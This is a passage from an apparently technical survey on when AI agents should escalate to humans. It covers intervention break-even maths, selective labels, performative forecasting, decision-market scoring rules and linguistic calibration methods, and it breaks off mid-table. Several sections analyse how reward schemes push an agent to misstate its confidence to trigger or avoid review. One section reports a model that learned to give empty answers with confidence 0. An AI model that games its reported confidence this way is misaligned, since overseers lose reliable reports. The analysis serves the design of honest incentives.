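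Neither a larger critic nor a better trigger threshold solved the problem. Increasing the critic's size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters did not improve its predictions of failure. On HotpotQA, Qwen scored 54 percent with the best threshold, below the 57 percent it scored without a critic. It scored 51 percent with the usual threshold and 49 percent when interventions were equally frequent but random. With 100 questions, that two-point difference is too small to show that the critic's timing helped.

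However, the experiment is not a clean test of accurate probabilities, because the critic's expected calibration error was still between 0.13 and 0.15 after recalibration. The critic also raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, it intervened three or more times on 78, although Qwen would have failed only 42 on its own.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from perfect predictions by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, the three agents would gain between 4.0 and 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain between 6.7 and 11.0 points. A team can't do that with a live migration, but could with two copies of the database. The low limit on the gain from perfect predictions supports the paper's main point that an agent told to try again usually fails again.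 This limit applies to retries by the same model, and a person or a stronger model might rescue many more runs.

### When intervening breaks even

Let f be the share of tasks that fail without intervention. Suppose intervening rescues a fraction r of these and disrupts a fraction d of the tasks that would have succeeded. The success rate then changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d.

The change is positive when f(r + d) exceeds d, so intervention helps when

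f > d/(r + d).

Of the 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 on its own, and intervention rescued 7 of them, so r is 0.17. Intervention also disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so d is 0.19. The break-even failure rate is 0.53, and the actual rate of 0.42 is below it, so intervening lost a net four questions. If every question were a database migration where success is worth 10 points more than failure, intervening would lose 0.4 points per migration, before any deduction for the intervention itself.

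Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89 percent of the time, and intervention rescued about 12 percent of the failures and disrupted about 56 percent of the successes. At those rates of rescue and disruption, intervention helps overall if more than 82 percent of runs fail, so the pilot predicted a gain, and the full test on 202 tasks showed one. But only about 5 of the 50 runs succeeded without intervention, so the disruption rate is very uncertain. The researchers also tested the method only on more tasks of the same type.

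The formula is an accounting identity, so it always matches the outcome when all three rates come from the same runs. It predicts the outcome only when the rates come from a pilot. The paper's pooled counts for HotpotQA and GAIA also do not match its success rates. GLM's 58 rescues and 13 disruptions would be a clear gain, but its success rate did not rise on either benchmark. The estimated rates for each model are therefore less trustworthy than the success rates in the table.

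An average over a benchmark can hide runs in which intervening would help. If f, r and d describe runs with one history instead of a whole benchmark, the formula gives the intervention advantage for that history, assuming each success is worth 1 point and intervening itself deducts no points. A controller that could estimate this advantage would intervene only when it is positive.

### How current methods decide when to defer

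DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold from two losses, both measured relative to acting correctly. If escalating loses c and a wrong action loses w, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/w. In the database example, asking loses 1 point and a mistake loses 10, so the threshold is again 0.9. They treat the person's decision as correct by definition.

They tested whether models could apply this rule when a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, which sets the threshold at 75 percent. Qwen3.5-9B chose the right action 62 percent of the time before it received the costs. Stating the costs or letting it reason at length made little difference, but doing both raised the figure to 79 percent. After fine-tuning on worked calculations, it made one error in the test, on a borderline case, and did equally well on a dataset left out of training. The training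 taught the model to compare costs but not to estimate its own chance of being right. For that, it relied on the statistical rule's accuracy, which the prompts still stated. When the researchers removed that figure, the model invented one and chose correctly about 84 percent of the time.

In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes each action, and a large model takes over that step if the small model's token probabilities show too much uncertainty. The researchers used 100 recorded tasks to choose an uncertainty threshold that would result in about five large-model calls per task. They never ran the large model while choosing the threshold, so the threshold isn't based on any estimate of how much the large model would help.

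Deferring uncertain steps to a larger model still worked well. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B succeeded in 68 percent of tasks alone and 79 percent when it could defer to Qwen3-480B, which matched the larger model's success rate alone. Running all the tasks cost about $15 with deferral and $52 with the larger model alone. Deferring at random gave 76 percent, so most of the gain came from using the larger model, and choosing uncertain steps added about 3 points. Uncertainty can be a reasonable substitute for the advantage of intervening here because the helper is a stronger model that chooses the action itself, whereas the agents in *The Intervention Paradox* had to find a better action on their own.

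On ALFWorld, ReDAct called the large model mostly late in a task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further down a bad path. For tasks with irreversible steps, help may be most valuable earlier.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) also found that good results on individual decisions may not carry over to a whole task. Bailo tested fast models that choose actions in the video game Doom and can defer to a slower reasoning model. On recorded decisions, deferring the least confident 30 percent rather than deferring at random helped more for models whose confidence had a higher AUROC. But no version reached the exit in 33 live games, where signs of being stuck could also trigger deferral.

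Kiyani and colleagues' "value of support" comes closest to the intervention advantage. It is the probability that help would materially improve the output, given the task and the agent's own attempt. A developer chooses what share of useful opportunities for help the agent may miss, and the method aims to have the agent ask as rarely as possible within that limit. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support exceeds a threshold.

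The method learns this value while the agent works. The agent always asks for help when the current estimate is above the threshold, and sometimes asks at random when it is below, to find cases where help is useful despite the low estimate. Each time the agent asks, the method compares the outputs with and without help. It gives extra weight to the randomly chosen cases because each represents many others in which the agent did not ask.

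The researchers tested three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. For each model and task, they set the method's limit to the share of useful opportunities that the model missed when it decided for itself. Thresholding the model's own confidence gave unstable results, and in some cases the method asked much more often than the model did. With a score learned from a numerical representation of the prompt, the method asked less often in all 12 combinations of model and task.

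This value of support still leaves out part of the advantage. For tasks with a right answer, it counts cases where help turned a wrong answer into a right one, but it treats help that turned a right answer into a wrong one the same as help that changed nothing. A method that optimizes it could recommend an intervention that rescues many runs and disrupts even more. The measure also gives every improvement equal weight, whether the help prevents a typing error or a lost table. Kiyani and colleagues suggest a continuous measure of improvement as future work.

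### Training on the advantage itself

A developer could instead train a model to predict the intervention advantage. The most direct labels come from paired continuations. The developer saves the state of a run, lets the agent finish on its own, restores the state, and lets the agent finish with help. The label D is the payoff with help minus the payoff without it, minus the cost of help. If the model predicts a, the reward −(a − D)² is highest on average when a equals the expected value of D, which is the advantage.

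When a task only requires an answer, recorded outputs can provide the pairs. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) studies safety monitoring with a small classifier and an expert model that takes more compute. For each example, it takes the probability the expert gave to the correct label and subtracts the probability the classifier gave to it. A second small model learns to predict this difference from internal representations. The difference is negative when the expert would make the result worse, so this target does account for disruption.

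If the developer cannot restore the state, they can toss a coin to decide whether to intervene. The label is then 2U if the run got help and −2U if it continued without help, where U is the payoff. The label's average is the expected payoff with help minus the expected payoff without it, which is again the advantage. Each label requires only one continuation, but it is noisier than a paired difference. This approach also makes some runs continue when help would have been better. For the migration in the opening example, each such run loses an average of 2.45 points, so few teams would do this on a live database. The method of Kiyani and colleagues avoids this by using randomization only to add requests for help. This works because both outputs are available whenever the method asks, whereas nobody sees how a migration would have ended if the agent had not asked.

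Labels take a lot of work to collect because payoffs vary so much. For the same migration, estimating the advantage to within a standard error of 0.5 points would take about 100 pairs of continuations, and one continuation in each pair needs an administrator. A model can learn from a single noisy pair at each of many points, but it still needs enough pairs to average out the noise. The labels also apply only to a particular helper, so the old pairs overstate the value of asking if a less experienced administrator takes over.

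The payoffs from continuing and asking also depend on later decisions. Having another chance to ask before the agent deletes the old table makes continuing now safer. A developer who adds such a check therefore changes the payoff from continuing, and the advantage of asking, at every earlier step.

The first results suggest that these labels may be worth collecting. *Calibration Is Not Control* reports an experiment that changed only the training label, from failure to the utility of intervening, and kept the input features, estimator and routing method the same. Regret, the utility lost by not choosing the best action, fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a further test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper, the controller handed over fewer tasks (35 percent instead of 48 percent) and succeeded more often (45 percent instead of 37 percent).

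### A probability plus a model of the alternatives

Defenders of general confidence can accept all of this and still use the success probability, because the advantage, (1 + k)(q − p) − c, contains p, the agent's chance of success if it continues. A separate model could estimate q, the chance of success with help, and ordinary software could combine the two estimates with the team's costs. If the team changes administrators, it needs a new estimate of q but can keep the agent's confidence. If an outage becomes less harmful, the team only has to change k. A model trained directly on the advantage might need new labels in both cases.

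*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives this reply a theoretical basis. If an estimate of the person's accuracy equals the true probability that the person is right, given the input, comparing it with the model's own chance of being right gives the best rule for delegating. The paper shows that a less precise estimate is also enough, as long as it separates the cases the person should handle from those the model should handle.

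Ordinary calibration of the two estimates is not enough to decide when the agent should ask. Suppose the agent has a 0.92 chance of being right on each of 100 changes, while the administrator would get 98 percent of one half right and 86 percent of the other half. An estimate that gives her 0.92 on every change is calibrated, but it implies that asking never helps. Asking about the half she handles well would actually gain 0.4 points per change, after subtracting 0.2 for the delay. The model of the helper therefore has to distinguish the changes she is good at from the rest. Past tickets may be a poor guide because they cover only the changes that someone chose to refer to her.

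Small errors in the two estimates also matter, because the payoffs multiply them. With a penalty of 9, an error of 0.02 in the difference between q and p shifts the estimated advantage by 0.2 points, as much as the delay deducts. Training on the advantage targets this difference directly, but noise in the labels could easily cause errors of the same size. The fall in regret in *Calibration Is Not Control* shows what a developer can gain over using a failure label alone, but it is not evidence against a system that combines a calibrated probability with a good model of the helper.

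## When the confidence changes what happens next

Scoring a confidence estimate requires an outcome to compare it with. When the estimate controls a gate, it determines whether anyone sees that outcome, and sometimes what the outcome is. A team that trains its database agent on results from live use can therefore end up with misleading confidence estimates even if it uses a proper scoring rule.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

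Suppose the agent rates 1,000 changes at 0.8, although 95 percent of them would be right. The gate sends them all to an administrator, who writes her own version of each. The team earns 0 points instead of 500 and never learns that the ratings were too low, because nobody has run the agent's versions. If the agent instead rates changes at 0.95 and only 80 percent are right, the team soon sees the failures and can lower the ratings.

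Live results therefore correct overconfidence above the threshold but not underconfidence below it. Early bad luck can also keep a rating too low. Suppose a type of change succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the team sets its rating to the success rate of the first 20. The chance that three or more of those fail is about 7.5 percent. If that happens, the rating is 0.85 or lower and the agent stops running such changes, so no later success can raise the rating.

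When a decision determines whether an outcome is observed, researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have failed to appear or committed another crime, the outcomes that risk-assessment tools predict. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending and hiring, where a lender sees repayment only on loans it makes and an employer sees performance only from people it hires.

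Reweighting the observed cases to resemble the missing ones does not work for a strict gate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from selected outcomes under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, selection must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A software gate that uses only the confidence satisfies the first assumption but violates the second, because it never runs a change rated 0.8. A person who chooses which changes to run may also violate the first, by using information missing from the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even when the records contain everything relevant.

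The team could run some of the low-rated changes anyway to check whether their ratings are too low. Suppose it tries 50 changes rated 0.8 and plans to raise the rating if at least 45 succeed. If the true success rate is 0.95, there is a 96 percent chance that at least 45 will succeed, and the team then gains an average of half a point on every later change of this type. If 0.8 is correct, there is only a 5 percent chance that the team will raise the rating wrongly, but the test loses an average of 50 points. Testing changes rated 0.3 would lose an average of 6 points each if that rating is correct, so a team would rarely want to do it.

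Expert judgment is a less risky source of labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts decide consistently. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment makes it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions against real outcomes where these are certain, and against experts' guesses elsewhere. Similarly, before the administrator writes her own version of a change, the database team could have her record whether she thinks the agent's version would have worked. Some of her judgments will be wrong, so the team should check them on changes that did run.

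### Forecasts that alter the event

A gate can also change the outcome that the agent's confidence is meant to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such intervention effects as a separate problem from selective labels. Suppose a migration has a 0.6 chance of success if the agent works alone and 0.97 if an administrator reviews it and fixes any errors. The gate sends it to her whenever the agent's stated confidence is below 0.9, and the agent is scored on whether the migration succeeds. Stating any confidence below 0.9 then leads to a 97 percent success rate, and stating 0.9 or higher leads to a 60 percent success rate, so no stated confidence can match the actual success rate.

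Standard scoring theory excludes this situation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy, in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. An agent that can influence the event can raise its reward by choosing a report for its effect. Under both the Brier score and RLCR, the agent's best report for this migration is just under 0.9, which is low enough to bring in the reviewer but otherwise as close as possible to 0.97.

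The agent has the same incentive on migrations that need no review. If it would succeed 96 percent of the time alone, it earns an expected RLCR reward of 0.922 by stating 0.96, but 0.935 by stating 0.89 and getting help. With a delay penalty of 0.2, the team would earn 0.6 points without the review and 0.5 with it. The agent still earns more by stating 0.89, because its reward includes the reviewer's improvement but not the delay.

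Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecast has had its effect. The strict gate above has no fixed point. A gradual one can. Suppose the team reviews the first migration with probability 1 − c, where c is the stated confidence, so that the chance of success is

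0.6 + 0.37(1 − c).

This equals c when c is about 0.71. But the best report under the Brier score is 0.66, and the migration then succeeds 72 percent of the time. Under RLCR the best report is 0.56, and the migration succeeds 76 percent of the time. RLCR produces the larger gap here because it also rewards success, and a lower report makes a review more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast affects the outcome, the report that maximizes a proper score generally does not match the forecaster's beliefs. For a yes-or-no event, if the forecast's influence is bounded, a scoring rule can be designed to make the best reports as close as desired to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible for more than two outcomes, so it would not work for an agent that gives separate probabilities for success, a clean rollback and corrupted records. In *Scoring Rules for Performative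 Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a model with audits and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation where strictly proper rules do not.

Even a perfect fixed point would not be enough for the team to decide whether to review the migration. The 0.71 is the chance of success under the team's current review policy, but the decision depends on the chance without review, 0.6, and the chance with it, 0.97. The agent should therefore forecast whether the migration would succeed without review. The gate can't change the answer, but if the administrator reviews the migration, nobody can observe what would have happened without review, so the problem of missing outcomes returns.

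### When honesty gets a worse score

If the choice of action depends on the forecasts, a forecaster can improve its score by steering the choice towards an action whose result is easy to predict. Researchers studied this in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In these markets, traders forecast the result of each available action, and a decision-maker, called the principal, uses their forecasts to choose one.

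Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. The principal takes whichever plan the forecaster reports as better, then penalizes the forecaster by the Brier score of its forecast for that plan.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance for plan A | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Stated chance for plan B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plan taken | A | B |
| Forecaster's expected penalty | 0.24 | 0.09 |
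| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for plan A and 0.09 for plan B. The forecaster therefore expects a lower penalty if it gets the principal to choose plan B, which will almost certainly fail. Nobody can detect the lie about plan A from the results, because the principal never tries that plan and the forecast for plan B was accurate.

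*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a trader is paid for how much she improves on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader knows that solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the figure for wind. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns 0 because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is less likely to be profitable, and she earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

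### Choosing at random

One remedy is for the principal to choose partly at random. It might take the plan with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other plan 5 percent of the time. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the plan taken, so a score for the rarely chosen plan is multiplied by 20. These weights cancel the probabilities, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the principal had tried both plans. In the example, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. The false report now has an expected penalty of 0.63, because the principal sometimes tests the forecast of 0.05 for plan A.

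*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) characterizes all the proper scoring rules for this setting, including those that use random choice. It shows that a strictly proper rule exists whenever the principal gives every action a positive probability. If the principal always takes the best-looking action, no rule can strictly reward honesty about the others, because forecasts for actions that the principal never takes cannot affect the score.

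Choosing at random would also reveal the outcomes that a gate hides, but the principal would sometimes have to take an action it believes is worse. Choosing plan B 5 percent of the time lowers the average chance of success from 0.6 to 0.575. For the database team, running 1 percent of the changes rated 0.3 would lose an average of only 0.06 points per change, but some of those changes would damage live data. Each resulting score would also count 100 times, which would make the training signal very noisy. A smaller probability would reduce the damage but increase the noise.

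*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by having experts forecast a substitute outcome that can be observed whatever the principal does. The database agent could predict whether a change will pass a rehearsal on a copy of the database. The team can rehearse every change and still run only the best ones. But the agent then learns to predict rehearsal results, and rehearsals may miss failures that occur only under live traffic.

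### A share in the result

The principal can instead reward the forecaster for the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a forecaster who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They prove that every proper scoring rule here amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the principal's project. A share pays in proportion to the principal's utility, so the forecaster gains from recommending the best action.

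Selling an expert shares at a range of prices also reveals how good the expert expects the action to be. Suppose each share pays 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the expert can buy shares at every price from 0 to 1. An expert who expects a 0.6 chance of success buys all the shares priced below 0.6. If the highest price paid counts as the stated confidence, the expert's profit is half the RLCR reward, because the prices have the same role as the evenly spread user thresholds described earlier.

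RLCR therefore removes the incentive to lie in the two-plan example, because an honest forecaster's expected reward is p², which rises with the chance of success p. The forecaster gets 0.36 by letting the principal take plan A and at most 0.01 by steering it to plan B. Chen and Kash report that Othman and Sandholm derived the same reward in 2010 for a principal who always chooses the action most likely to succeed. The rule gives a strict incentive for accuracy only about the plan taken. Stating 0.5 for plan B instead of 0.1 would not change the reward, so the principal could not rely on the forecast for plan B if plan A became unavailable.

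The argument also requires that only success matters. Suppose success is worth 1 point. Plan A has a 0.95 chance of success and loses 9 points if it fails, while plan B has a 0.85 chance and loses 1 point. Plan B is worth more to the team, 0.7 points against 0.5. But the RLCR reward is higher for plan A, 0.90 against 0.72, so the agent gains by understating plan B's chances until the team takes plan A. Chen and Kash give a rule that uses the principal's utility instead. The score is 2Uu − U², where U is the expected utility implied by the report and u is the utility obtained. An honest agent has an expected score of 0.49 for plan B and 0.25 for plan A.

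To base rewards on utility, the developer must be able to measure it, including delays and damage that appear later. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from the recommendation, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about the action's expected utility. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would again favor actions with predictable results. This restriction doesn't matter when an action has only two possible payoffs, since the expected utility then determines the probability of each. But if a team also wants to know how likely a failed migration is to corrupt records, the same reward can't strictly incentivize an honest forecast of that.

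### A gate that only scores what it runs

The database gate differs from the two-plan example because one of its options, asking a person, produces no outcome to score the agent's forecast against. Suppose the developer applies a reward to the changes that run and gives 0 for those the agent asks about. The next table shows how the agent's best report depends on the reward. In the last column, the reward is the team's payoff plus the score from Chen and Kash's utility rule.

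| True chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | Payoff plus utility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.9 | 0.9 | Below 0.9 |
| 0.85 | Below 0.9 | 0.9 | Below 0.9 |
| 0.95 | Below 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the Brier penalty alone, running a change can only lower the reward, so the agent always asks. RLCR instead rewards the agent for exaggerating its confidence whenever the true chance of being right is between 0.45 and 0.9. For example, a change with a 0.5 chance of being right earns an expected 0.09 if the agent states 0.9 and nothing if it states 0.5, but the team loses 4 points on average by running it.

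The reward in the last column avoids both errors because it counts asking as worth 0 to the team and running a bad change as worth less than 0. The developer can calculate it without knowing how the agent's version would have turned out. But like the payoff alone, it leaves the confidence uninformative below the threshold. RLCR is also safe if the developer can score every change, for example by running them all on copies during training, because the gate then has no effect on the reward.

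### Using more than one forecaster

Another way to avoid random choice is to have two forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum scoring, in which one forecaster gains what the other loses. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances for plans A and B, and the principal averages their forecasts and takes the plan with the higher average. Each forecaster's reward is the other's Brier penalty minus its own. If both are honest, each gets 0 whichever plan the principal takes, so neither gains when the principal takes a plan that is easier to predict.

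If one agent says plan A has no chance, the average for plan A is 0.3, still above 0.1, so the principal takes plan A and the liar loses an expected 0.36. The liar could make the principal take plan B by also claiming that plan B has a 0.9 chance, but it would then lose 0.64. The paper proves that this combination gives forecasters an incentive to be honest about the chosen action. The combination requires a second forecaster that does not cooperate with the first, which may be hard to ensure if both are copies of the same model.

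### Evidence from language models

Damani and colleagues tested a related incentive, in which the model itself chooses the answer that its confidence describes. They continued training a model that they had already trained for correctness on HotpotQA, this time with only the Brier reward. They report that it soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its accuracy 0 and its Brier score perfect. This is the deliberate failure described earlier, and an extreme version of choosing plan B.

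The collapse did not occur when they applied the same reward only to the text in which the model analyzed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent, because the reward no longer trained the part of the output containing the answer. But the stated confidence was less informative than with RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.08 compared with 0.03, and an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.69.

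Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a version that used the logarithmic score. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the logarithmic score, it gave invalid answers almost every time and never predicted correctly. With RLCR, it was right 34.4 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not fall into this pattern, and its accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR. A bad incentive does not always change a model's behavior, and they suggest that whether it does depends on both the data and the size of the model.

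No gate or principal acted on the stated confidence in these experiments, so they cannot show whether a model would learn to misreport its confidence to influence someone else's decision. A developer could test this by training an agent with a working gate and also running every proposed change on a copy. If the agent had learned to exaggerate under RLCR, its reports would cluster at 0.9, and many of the changes reported with that confidence would turn out to be wrong when run on the copies.

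## Confidence written for a person who decides

When a person reads the agent's confidence, she combines it with what she already knows about the change. She may also react to the number, or to the wording around it, in ways the theory does not assume. In response, some researchers adjust the confidence to what the reader already believes, and others train models on the decisions readers make.

### When a higher rating is a worse sign

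Suppose an agent rates 200 changes at 0.6 and another 200 at 0.8. An administrator looks at each change before she sees its rating, and half the changes in each group worry her because they affect a busy database table. The table below gives the share of changes that are right.

| | Rated 0.6 | Rated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that worry her | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Changes that do not | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both ratings are calibrated, since each column averages to its rating. Her worry is informative too, because 65 percent of the changes that worry her are right, compared with 75 percent of the others. But among the changes that worry her, those with the higher rating are right less often. This could happen if the agent gives 0.8 to short commands and 0.6 to long scripts. On a busy database table, a short command might lock out users, while a long script might move the rows in small batches.

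If a wrong change loses 2 points, the threshold is 0.67. Running every change rated 0.8 earns 80 points, and running only those that do not worry her earns 100. She does best by also running the worrying changes rated 0.6, which brings the total to 110. She is unlikely to discover this rule, because it means running worrying changes rated 0.6 while asking about worrying changes rated 0.8. With the usual penalty of 9, this reversal does no harm because only the changes in the bottom right cell are worth running. But she would still miss out on 100 points if she relied on the ratings alone, since neither reaches the threshold of 0.9.

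A decision rule is monotone if more confidence from either the model or the person never makes action less likely. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone rule performs worse than the best rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. This can happen even if the model reports the exact probability given everything it can observe, because the person has information the model lacks.

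### Calibration within levels of the reader's confidence

The paper proposes a property called human-alignment. It requires that if the model and the person are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the first group succeeds at least as often. The example violates this in two places. Among the changes that worry the administrator, the success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 as the rating rises. Among the changes rated 0.6, the success rate is 0.7 when the administrator is worried but only 0.5 when the administrator is not.

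Some monotone rule is optimal if the confidence is perfectly aligned, and close to optimal if violations are no larger than α in all but a small share of cases. With the usual database payoffs, the paper's bound on the difference works out to 14.5α points per change.

A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the system's confidence separately within each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The administrator first records whether a change worries her. The system then shows her how often past changes with the same rating and level of worry were right. In the example, she would see 0.7 and 0.6 for the worrying changes and 0.5 and 1.0 for the others, and could compare each number directly with her threshold. This method requires outcome data for every level of worry, and the corrections may not suit a colleague who worries about different things.

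The researchers looked for signs of the problem in existing data from 471 people, who made 15,063 predictions with advice from a classifier. They dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognized cities and guessed whether someone had a high income. People became more confident when the classifier was more confident, whatever they had thought at first. People with advice ranked cases better than the classifier alone only on the city task, where alignment was almost perfect. When dating paintings, people had an AUROC of 0.73 without advice and 0.82 with it, while the classifier's was 0.87. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers urge caution in comparing them.

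Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with a card game experiment on 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

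That comparison varied the players' own evidence, which a developer usually can't change. Another group tested the remedy. The researchers recalibrated the AI's confidence for the worst-aligned group, using data from 302 additional players. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. For players whose first guess was poor, the evidence for even this gain was weak. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer corrections or more data.

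Alignment may help more when someone uses the same system repeatedly. Suppose the administrator has three levels of worry and the agent uses 100 different ratings. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right action for each of 300 combinations. With perfect alignment, she has to learn only three thresholds, one for each level of worry. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that, in this case, total regret over T decisions can grow roughly in proportion to √(3T) instead of √(300T), ignoring logarithmic factors. In tests on data from two studies of people, a learning algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that did not, even when alignment was imperfect. The theory requires the decision-maker to learn how well each action would have turned out, which a database team doesn't learn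 when the administrator writes her own version of a change.

### Scoring the forecast a reader makes

Recalibration changes only the confidence number, but a reader also responds to the rest of the message. Three methods from 2024 therefore use a reader's response as a training signal. All three used models that are now well behind the best available.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables a reader to make calibrated forecasts, so the definition depends on the reader. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages.

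In the first stage, the model writes many paragraphs in reply to the same request. A second model summarizes them in one paragraph and states how confident to be in each claim, based on how often it appeared. For example, if 90 percent of the paragraphs name the same band in answer to a music question, the summary gives that answer with high confidence. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to write such summaries directly.

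The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer. Suppose answer A has a 0.6 chance of being right and answer B has a 0.4 chance. A paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities has an expected reward of −0.67. One that leads the reader to give A 0.95 has an expected reward of −1.23. Overstating the case for A therefore lowers the expected reward, even though A is more likely to be right.

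Band and colleagues report that the trained model was significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. This held with both human and simulated readers. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biography writing, none of which were in the training data.

"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" calls its second training stage "decision-based", but the reward contains no payoffs. The paper considers training on the results of users' decisions but concludes that such rewards are too hard to obtain, so it applies a general-purpose scoring rule to a simulated reader's belief instead. RLCR, from 2025, applies a scoring rule to the model's stated numerical confidence and needs no simulated reader, but it does not train the tone or supporting details that also influence a reader.

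### Rewarding what a listener accepts

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) makes the reward depend on the reader's decision. A speaker model gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model, Mistral-7B, accepts or rejects each answer. The listener is prompted to ignore its own knowledge, and software removes the answer itself from the text, so the listener has to judge by how confident the speaker sounds. An answer counts as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it exceeds 0.66, the median in the training data.

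The method then compares pairs of responses to the same question. Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones are equally good. A rejected right answer is worse, and an accepted wrong answer is worst. Training makes the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

Across three speaker models, the listener's AUROC rose by an average of 20.7 percentage points, and its calibration error fell by 7.8 points. In a test on 100 questions, people accepted 47 percent fewer wrong answers but not significantly fewer right ones. The trained models hedged more when unsure and said "I don't know" more often.

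The ranking suits a database team in that it ranks a bad change that runs as the worst outcome. But a ranking can't show how much worse that outcome is, so a team that loses 2 points for a wrong change would get the same training data as a team that loses 9. The threshold of 0.66 isn't based on anyone's payoffs either.

A large drop in accepted errors also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose an administrator accepts 30 right changes and 20 wrong ones, and training cuts the wrong ones by 47 percent, to about 11. Her loss would fall from 150 points to about 65, but she would still do better by rejecting every change.

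### Predicting whether the reader will be right

*Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduced CalibRAG, a method for systems that look up documents before they give advice. CalibRAG trains a separate forecaster to predict whether a user who reads the advice will reach the right answer. It doesn't train the model that writes the advice.

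To create the training labels, the system retrieves 20 documents for each question, and Llama-3.1-8B writes advice based on each one. A simulated user, by default the same model, reads the advice and answers the question ten times. The label is the share of those answers that are right, and the forecaster learns to predict it under a logarithmic loss. In use, the forecaster estimates how likely each retrieved document is to lead to a right answer. The system then gives the user advice based on the highest-scoring document, along with the forecast. If no document scores above 0.5, the system can rewrite the search and try again.

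The next table compares CalibRAG with models fine-tuned to state their own confidence, on questions from Natural Questions with a keyword search.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a number from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
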